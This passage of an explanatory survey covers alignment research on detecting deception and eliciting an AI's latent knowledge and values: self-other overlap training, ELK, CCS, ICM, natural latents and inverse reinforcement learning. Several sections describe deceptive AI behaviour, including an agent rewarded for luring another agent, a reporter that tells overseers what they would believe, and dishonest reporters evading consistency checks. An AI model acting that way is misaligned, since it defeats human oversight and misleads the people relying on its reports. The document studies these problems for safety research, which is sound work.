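Carauleanu and colleagues also tested the idea in a simple game. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that doesn't know follows the blue agent. One version of the game rewards the blue agent for luring the red agent to the false landmark. The researchers took a blue agent trained on that version and trained it further with the overlap loss added, while still rewarding deception. Afterward, it behaved much like an agent that had never been rewarded for deception.

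The "self" activations came from moments when the red agent was out of sight, and the "other" activations came from the same moments with the red agent added to the blue agent's view. Matching them therefore encourages the blue agent to act as if nobody were following it. In this game that means heading straight for the goal, which is honest. If the red agent were slow and needed the blue agent to wait, the same training would encourage the blue agent to leave it behind.

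The researchers also found that the average overlap, when measured over at least 500 observed episodes, distinguished honest agents from deceptive ones with 100% accuracy. They hope such a measure would be hard for a deceptive system to fake. But the honest agent in this game had no reason to take notice of the red agent, so the measure may detect indifference as well as honesty.

The method weakens the distinction between self and other, which helping someone usually depends on. A user who asks for a coffee wants the assistant to bring one, not get one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues recognize the problem. In the game they added a penalty for departing from the original agent's movements, and in the language models they changed one layer's activations using prompts about a single kind of situation. These measures limit the damage by having a developer decide where the distinction should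 not matter. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which proposes a different approach to modelling other agents, calls the method "primarily intuition-driven" and notes that it depends on correctly locating the representations of self and other. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

Carauleanu and colleagues suggest eventually increasing the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and of the user's. The effect on learned values would depend on which representation changed. If neither is held fixed, training could reduce the loss by making the model want what the user wants, or by making it represent the user as wanting what the model already wants.

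## Logical consistency as a description of truth

Consistency training makes a model process two prompts alike. A model should also treat a statement and its negation as opposites, because if one is true, the other is false. Some researchers hope that logical properties like this describe truth well enough to locate a model's beliefs among its activations, without labels for which statements are true. A belief here means information about the world that the model uses to make predictions, whether or not the model states it.

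If this worked, a developer could find out whether a model represents an answer as good for the user, instead of relying on whether a rater liked it.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor takes in video of the vault and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. That plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to take account of the picture, so its activations contain information that the video doesn't show.

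The developer therefore adds a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and at least two very different reporters would get all of those cases right:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator searches those variables for the diamond.
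- The *human simulator* takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that answer.

The two disagree only when a theft is invisible on camera, which is when an honest answer matters most. The human simulator even scores better if the people who label the training data make mistakes, because it reproduces those mistakes.

Better data would help only up to a point. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates the best possible reasoner with human concepts. AI assistants could teach people new concepts, but training a predictor may be a much more efficient way to discover facts about the world than any process people can follow. Christiano and colleagues concluded that they also needed to constrain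 the reporter's form.

### Five regularizers and a counterexample to each

They looked for a regularizer that would favour the direct translator regardless of what the predictor had learned. They rejected a proposal if they found one plausible case where it would fail, so their counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would.

Penalizing complexity favors the translator only if its dictionary is simpler than the human simulator's model of human reasoning. The size of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, a rule for finding people or diamonds among them could be very long. The human simulator stays the same size however detailed the predictor becomes, so at some point it is the simpler of the two.

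*Penalizing computation time* can favor the translator, because it can reuse the predictor's conclusions while the simulator has to infer its own from the video. A large enough predictor could again reverse the advantage, because the translator would have to read a huge number of variables. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less decisive than those against their earlier proposals, since a clever data set might make simulating a person slow enough for the translator to keep its advantage.

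Training can penalize a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that needs the video is suspect, whereas the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. But this penalty can favor a dishonest reporter. If a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and only later decides whether to steal it, what people will believe is settled before what will happen. A reporter that answers as soon as either is settled would then answer sooner than an honest one, and it would say the diamond is safe.

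One proposal is to penalize reporters that work with many predictors, because a translator fits one predictor's internal code, whereas a simulator works with any predictor that outputs video in the same format. But a bad reporter could evade the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and producing nonsense when connected to any other. This description would be short if the predictor follows from a few simple laws, as a simulation of physics might.

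A related trick defeats some later proposals, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Those proposals added tasks to the training objective that involve predicting people, and a human simulator should be detectable because it does well on them. But a scrambled simulator could do badly on these tasks and still be simpler and faster than a translator.

Penalizing inconsistency across inputs is the proposal that comes closest to using logic. Suppose that plans with a certain innocent-looking feature tamper with the camera 49% of the time and really protect the diamond 1% of the time, independently. The diamond then appears safe in about half of all cases. People who don't understand the feature would give tampering and real protection a 1% chance each, so when the diamond appears safe, the human simulator reports each of them half the time. Over all cases, it reports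 tampering 25% of the time and protection 25% of the time, but almost never both together. Independent events with those rates would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time, protection 1% of the time, and both together about 0.5% of the time, as independence requires.

A penalty on unexplained correlations like the simulator's would favour honesty here. But a dishonest reporter could work out which patterns a checker would find suspicious and avoid them in its answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone could determine the truth. They were less sure that it would always take less computation than honesty, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution.

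### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried using consistency on real language models. They argued that truth has logical properties that few other features in a model are likely to share. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe without labels, in three steps:

1. Turn each question into two texts with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
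2. Record the model's activations for each text. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be its last word.
3. Train the probe to convert the activations for the two texts into probabilities of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", with this loss:

loss = average over questions of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

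The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is zero when at least one of them is 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each term rules out a trivial way to minimize the other. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent, and one that assigns every statement a probability of 0 has no confidence penalty. To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For the probabilities in the top row, this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

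The bottom two rows have the same loss, although they give opposite answers. CCS can sort statements into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both labelings in their evaluation and reported the more accurate one.

Across ten data sets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much between prompt wordings as that of the models' own answers. In a further test, each prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. An honest reporter should behave this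 way, remaining accurate when the model's own answers become less accurate.

### Any yes-or-no feature has zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. The feature could be whether the question contains an even number of letters. Now let the probe assign p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms of the loss become:

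consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence: [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

The probe has a perfect loss, and its answer to every question is h. Ten questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of yes-or-no answers, and every set achieves a perfect loss, including the 1,023 that contain mistakes.

The problem also affects imperfect probes. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions reverses any probe's answers to those questions. The loss doesn't change if the confidence term is corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike.

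These theorems are about which probes exist. A real CCS probe is linear, so it can't compute every feature of a question. Which of the features it can compute it learns in training depends on salience, meaning how prominent a feature is in the activations. Truth might be the most salient feature, but the loss doesn't require it to be.

To see what CCS finds in practice, Farquhar and colleagues had the language model Chinchilla classify film reviews as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with a distracting word, either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the 50 CCS probes instead identified the random word with 100% accuracy, although they differed from the others only in their random starting values.

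The researchers used a more realistic distraction, the opinion of an expert called Alice, which they also chose at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the reviews. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt emphatically stated Alice's opinion several times. In another test, on classifying articles by topic, the prompt described Alice's general position but not her opinion on each article. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned Alice's answers for articles about companies, though the probes did relatively well on the other topics.

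Even where CCS succeeds, consistency may contribute little. Principal component analysis (PCA), applied to the difference between the two activations in each pair, finds the direction in which those differences vary most. It uses no probabilities or logical rule, yet its predictions were similar to those of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons that PCA was 97–98% as effective as CCS in the original experiments. The paired texts and the salience of truth in the original data seem to explain most of the results.

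Adding more laws of logic might exclude banana and shed, but it would not exclude the beliefs of a character who reasons well. If Alice never contradicts herself, her beliefs obey the same laws as the truth, even when some of them are false. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from the beliefs of someone it is simulating. In the vault example, the simulated person is the one watching the camera.

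### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a model's existing concepts to choose among consistent answers. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and α sets the relative weight of the two parts. The sum measures *mutual predictability*, which is how well the model can predict each label from all the others. If it gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. If it can only guess, at 0.5 each, the sum is −2.77. The rules about contradictions are simple ones, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right.

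Testing every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples and adds or revises one label at a time. It chooses the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the others, then repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score. To help it recover from a poor start, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, but fewer as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

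The paper illustrates the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two comparisons between cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible labellings. The reverse of the labelling that favours honesty and correct code is also free of contradictions, but the latter scores highest because it fits what the model has learned about the word "harmless".

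| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognizing misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The given labels were correct answers for the first two tasks, while for Alpaca each label was one crowd worker's judgment. ICM also did well on a task that people find hard, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written. It was right 79.7% of the time, compared with 80.5% after training on correct labels and 60% for human judges.

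Logical consistency was the less important part of the score. Removing the rules about contradictions made results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On Alpaca the rules were essential, mainly because without them the search gave almost every example the same label. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of the success.

They also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This used no human labels, so the reward model got its standards from a language model's own concepts. The assistant scored about as well on average as one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model was the judge, so the scores measure how well the assistant matched that model's preferences, which may differ somewhat from how well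 it served users.

ICM fails when the model wouldn't apply the intended concept unprompted. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They built pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it, and prompted the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. Labels that favour poems that mention the sun would be perfectly consistent, but the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

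An unusual value therefore still needs labels or an explicit description. Common values have a less visible problem. If a model's concept of a helpful answer already includes flattery, ICM will label flattering answers as helpful. Wen and colleagues say that people still have to check whether the model interprets a stated principle as intended.

### Where the supervision comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a mathematical account of why methods like ICM can work. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to all of them together:

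coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Suppose a model assigns one answer a probability of 0.5. Given that answer, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a second answer that fits with the first, and 0.1 to one that clashes with it. The coherence is log₂(0.5 × 0.9) = −1.15 for the pair that fits and log₂(0.5 × 0.1) = −4.32 for the pair that clashes. Without the minus signs, these are description lengths, the number of bits needed to write down the answers in the most efficient code based on the model's probabilities, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description.

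Coherence can therefore serve as a regularizer. Given N questions with correct labels and many more without, a learner can choose the set of answers that maximizes:

accuracy on the labelled questions − √[(2 × description length + c) / 2N]

The constant c depends on the acceptable risk of failure. The penalty matters most when there are few labels, because many sets of answers then fit the labels equally well.

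Any probability distribution over answers could define the description length. Qiu and colleagues prove that the distribution closest to the one that generates the correct answers gives the highest lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest approximation available. Debate between copies of a model is an exact case of their objective, and ICM optimizes a variant in which every label depends on all the others. In their account, the supervision for these methods comes from pretraining, so the methods only look unsupervised.

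The theorem covers learning with some correct labels. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture for learning without any, and they did not compare coherence directly with other regularizers. In their theory, the outcome depends on pretraining, which brings a model close to the text that people write. Where people are commonly mistaken, the answers they would give may therefore be more coherent than the true ones.

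### Stress tests

Standard benchmarks may overstate how well all of these methods work. In the usual data sets, no feature is more salient than truth, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built data sets that lack these advantages and tested a range of methods on two Llama 3.1 models. The methods included CCS and PCA probes, probes trained with labels on easy comparisons of size, and a method related to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges.

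Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of salience by taking pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and marking one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the mark was a statement that someone agreed with the solution, a cue for sycophancy. Most lost less than 5 points when the mark was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. They suggest that the statement of agreement lowered accuracy more because it was more salient to the model.

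Another test used public statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method tracked political leaning when the prompt was about political leaning. But when the prompt was about factual correctness, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched the political labels more closely than the factual ones. Developers use the prompt to specify which concept such a method should find, so this failure is more worrying than a loss of accuracy.

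Training sets with very few false or harmful examples had mixed effects. CCS and PCA probes did as well as usual on maths when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right. For computer commands, Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that used this imbalanced data scored above 0.75. The probe trained on easy comparisons instead scored 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller one.

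The last challenge mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. Some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time. But for every method, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores. A figure of 50% would mean that the political scores were just as spread out as the maths scores. Anyone using such a method to learn what a model values could mistake a noisy score on a contested question for a firm conviction.

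Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first trains a probe on the CCS loss for the hard task and on correct labels for an easy task at the same time, which they hoped would exclude irrelevant features. The second combines 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some of them track the truth, and weights them either by whether they agree with the rest or by how well they do on the easy task. Both remedies helped in some tests, as the PCA ensembles did with political statements, but neither worked reliably.

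Christiano and colleagues had recommended a more cautious ensemble for the vault, in which many reporters are trained with different regularizers and a plan is rejected if any of them reports tampering. Canavan's ensembles merge all the probes into a single score, which can be wrong even when a minority of the probes are honest. But letting any single probe reject a plan is practical only if most probes are right about ordinary cases, and hundreds of random probes would trigger rejections constantly.

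The tests are limited because mixing maths with politics is artificial, and because Canavan and colleagues did not include methods that fine-tune the whole model, such as the full version of ICM. They could detect the failures because they had the correct answers. But these methods are most useful to developers on questions that people can't answer, such as whether an AI system is breaking the law in a way nobody would notice. On those questions, a method could track the wrong feature for a long time before anyone found out.

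## Whether formal conditions can determine concepts and values

False beliefs can be as consistent as true ones, so the laws of logic do not determine which beliefs are true. Other formal conditions narrow the possibilities further, at least for concepts. If a latent variable meets two such conditions, any other learner that makes the same predictions must also represent that variable somewhere in its model, perhaps in a different form.

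### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two pieces of data, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be. Λ has to meet two conditions:

- *Mediation*: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
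- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to being one. It can be measured in either half of the container, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about the molecules in one half by observing those in the other.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and someone flips it in two runs of 1,000 flips. Alice's variable is the type of coin. Given the type, the two runs are independent, so mediation holds. Redundancy very nearly holds, because a 60% coin gives fewer than 500 heads less than once in a billion runs. Bob has never thought about types of coin, and his variable is the number of heads in the first run. This also satisfies mediation, because the count contains all the information the first run gives about the second.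 Alice can still work out her variable from Bob's by checking whether the count is above 500.

This works because Bob's variable accounts for everything the two runs have in common. Both runs reveal the type of coin, so Bob's variable must reveal it too. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent variable, so Alice's guarantee holds only if she can recover Λ from either one alone. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, the translation works in both directions.

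The theorem also covers variables that meet its conditions only approximately, as real variables usually do. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The variable to translate is whether heads or tails came up more often in a run of 1,000 flips. Two runs of the same coin nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair, so someone who has seen one run has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other run's majority. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

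A coin's exact bias would be a poor shared concept because 1,000 flips determine it only to within about 0.03. A learner who tracks the counts therefore cannot know its tenth decimal place.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the data into the same parts, and that each one's latent variable fully explains how the parts are related. A natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if there is some quantity that each part determines by itself, and the parts are independent given that quantity.

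The theorem is consistent with the proof that independence cannot identify disentangled factors, because it guarantees less. Any reversible recoding of a natural latent is also a natural latent. For example, if size and brightness together form a natural latent, so does the pair of mixtures produced by rotating them. The theorem therefore guarantees that Alice and Bob share the information, but not that they use the same coordinates. They may also use opposite directions, since a scale from harmful to beneficial carries the same information as one from beneficial to harmful.

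It is also unclear which of the concepts that matter for values are natural latents. Either half of a long, flattering answer would probably show that the answer is flattering. But whether a medical answer benefits the user might depend on a single wrong dose in the second half, which a reader couldn't predict from the first. Flattery would then meet the redundancy condition for a natural latent, but benefit would not, so two learners might be more likely to share the concept of a pleasing answer than that of a useful one. Dividing the data differently, for example into the user's later reports on two occasions, might reverse this.

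Wentworth and Lorell make no claim about values. They expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the parts are related, which suits a learner with limited capacity. This expectation is an intuition, not one of their theorems. Even a perfect translation of "benefit to the user" would only let a developer find the concept in a system, and the system might not pursue it.

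### A planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour, or policy π, as the product of two hidden things:

p(R) = π

The reward R assigns a value to each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour π and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

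Suppose a user always chooses a flattering answer over a more useful one. At least four explanations fit:

| Planner | Value of the flattering answer | Value of the useful answer | How the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | Takes the answer with the highest value |
| Inverted | −1 | 0 | Takes the answer with the lowest value |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the flattering answer whatever the values are |
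| Biased | 0.6 | 1 | Takes the answer that seems best, and flattery makes an answer seem 0.5 better |

Most people would find the biased planner the most believable, but all four predict the same choice. Watching the user for longer would not show which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, even if the observer already knows what the user would do in every possible situation, for any reward there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour.

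Acting on a guess is unsafe for observers who can't tell which reward is right. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an AI system does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst loss any behaviour could produce.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces both, and argue that preferring simplicity favours the wrong pairs.

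Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour has 1,000 lines. Any planner and reward that together produce the behaviour can serve as a program for it, with perhaps one more line to apply the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much shorter than 1,000 lines. But the pair with the perfect planner needs only about two lines more than the program for the behaviour. One line gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and the other picks the action with the highest reward. The pairs with the inverted and indifferent planners are about as short.

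A realistic pair probably has to specify more, including how strong each bias is in each situation and what counts as a mistake. For example, an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgments about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part with qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture.

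A further problem doesn't depend on any conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any pair, including the realistic one, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the description. Simplicity therefore can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not solve the problem. The indifferent planner is still among the simplest if we count running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three extreme pairs, but a person could then be described as indifferent in half of all situations and perfect in the other half.

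The argument has a gap, because the shortest program for someone's behaviour may well work by comparing options with goals. The program would then contain the goals, even if the formal pair labels all of it as planner. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who has a strong poker hand against Bob and calls instead of folding. She might want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, but the first program estimates her odds of winning from the cards and calls if they are above one half, while the second estimates them from Bob's manner and calls if they are below one half.

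Inspecting the program would settle the question only if its variables mean what their names suggest. The variables in a brain or a neural network have no names, so an observer first has to work out what they represent. A constraint that ties part of a network to a known concept might help, but people would have to supply the concept.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about the reward or the planner, which observation cannot supply. For example, the observer might assume that people choose better after checking the facts. If users who check the answers switch to the useful one, this assumption favours the biased planner. Without it, the observer could just as well conclude that checking facts makes people choose worse.

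Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has worked on learning people's biases along with their goals. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah agreed that to learn what people are trying to do, a system has to learn how they are trying to do it. Shah gave the example of hyperbolic discounting, a bias in which people discount the future more steeply than could plausibly be rational. Someone who takes $50 today over $100 next year may have this bias or may care little about next year, and calling the choice irrational already makes a normative assumption.

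People routinely judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and hope a small set of these would be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data. Errors in these assumptions could be serious, because a system with a mistaken model of people can be confidently wrong about what they want.

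### Which rewards the data leave indistinguishable

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards a learner could not tell apart even if it knew the planner and had unlimited data. They treat this ambiguity as harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same decisions.

Some of it is harmless. In potential shaping, the reward changes as follows:

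R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here action a leads from state s to state s′, each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, and Φ assigns a number to every state. If Φ is 4 in one intermediate state and 0 elsewhere, an agent gains 4γ on entering that state. It loses 4 on leaving one step later, and the delay reduces that loss to 4γ. The gain and loss cancel, so the best behaviour stays the same in any environment.

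Another ambiguity is dangerous because it may not affect behavior until conditions change. Suppose that in training, a confident answer helps the user half the time and misleads the user half the time. The true reward is 4 for helping and −2 for misleading, an average of 1. A false reward of −2 for helping and 4 for misleading has the same average, so both rewards would lead to the same behavior. If the system then moves to harder questions, where 90% of confident answers mislead, the true average is 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.4, and the false one is −0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.4. The false reward therefore favors giving more confident answers when the system should stop giving them.

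Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner's data depend only on the average value of each action, the learned reward could imply any value for actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment. The result holds only when rewards depend on the outcome as well as the action.

Other kinds of data leave less room:

| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
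|---|---|
| Choices of a perfect planner | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices of a planner who errs less when more is at stake | Potential shaping, and how reward divides among an action's outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, with similar errors | Shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for steps that never occur |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length, with similar errors | Only rewards for impossible steps |
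| Comparisons of fragments, without errors | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes everything except their order and which ones are zero |

A rater's errors are useful because their frequency shows how strongly the rater prefers one fragment to another. In the standard model, a rater who chooses the better fragment 73% of the time sees a reward gap of 1, and one who chooses it 88% of the time sees a gap of 2. If a rater never errs, the choices show only which fragment is better. Comparing fragments would also show that the reward for misleading users is false, if the rater can tell when a user has been misled.

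The results in the table depend on the assumed model of the rater. Most methods assume that a person comparing two clips prefers the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a counterexample in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). In one clip, a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare clips by *regret*, which is how far the actions fall short of the best possible ones.

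An unlimited number of preferences based on regret provably identifies a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one, but preferences based on total reward sometimes do not. For example, adding 3 to the reward for every step changes the rewards of two one-step clips from −1 and −2 to 2 and 1. The gap is still 1, so the preferences between the clips stay the same, but an agent that did best by finishing quickly now does best by continuing for as long as possible.

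Knox and colleagues also collected preferences from people in a simple grid world, and the regret model predicted those preferences better and led to better behaviour. They could check the behaviour because they had defined the game's true reward, but nobody has such a reference for what people want in general.

### Consistency axioms

A different approach is to require a system's preferences to be consistent. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit, three cents poorer. In coherence arguments, losses like this are the reason to assign every outcome a number, its utility, and choose the action with the highest expected utility.

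These axioms exclude very little behaviour, as Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, points out. For any agent, let h be everything that has happened so far, and define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise

Even a robot that twitches at random maximizes a utility function, because we can choose one that gives it 1 at every step for whatever it does, and no other behaviour scores higher. The same construction describes a person as a perfect planner whose reward is 1 for whatever they do. Without restrictions on what the utility may depend on, consistency therefore doesn't show that a system pursues goals in the ordinary sense, let alone which goals.

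*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out, and that it applies to preferences inside a system as well as to behaviour. In one example, an assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by giving up everything except evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence, but if the assistant in fact wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change.

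Grace guesses that such changes usually make a system pursue its goals more effectively, because conflicting preferences waste effort. The strength of this pressure is unknown, and Grace notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. *there are no coherence theorems* goes further than Shah by disputing that every system must either maximize expected utility or waste resources.

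*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. The utility function for the twitching robot has to list every twitch, whereas "win at chess" is short and predicts a great many moves. A short utility function that predicts behavior well is therefore some evidence of a goal. Training can also push a system toward goal-directed behavior, which the axioms alone do not, since a system that scores well only by achieving certain outcomes has to act as if those outcomes matter.

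Neither reply shows that consistent values are good ones. Removing the assistant's conflict would make it better at pursuing whatever goals it already had. Similarly, a model could rank outcomes in almost any order and still have the low rate of circular preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found in large models.

### Low-dimensional values

If formal conditions can't determine values, people have to supply some information. How much they have to supply depends on how many possibilities the conditions leave. If only 1,024 sets of values were plausible, ten yes-or-no answers could pick out one, provided each answer excluded half of those remaining.

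*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* makes a case for optimism. It proposes that evolution controls human motivation through a small number of simple channels, so that values vary along few dimensions. The inconsistency of human values would then be a sign of this compression. The post relies on a formula by Abbeel and Ng for how many demonstrations are enough to learn from an expert:

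m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of dimensions, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of failure. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 dimensions and about 120 million for ten.

The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but the post treats that number as necessary. The formula does not rule out learning 1,000-dimensional values from far fewer demonstrations. Reducing the number of dimensions also does not solve the problem of the planner, since even a single dimension has two opposite directions.

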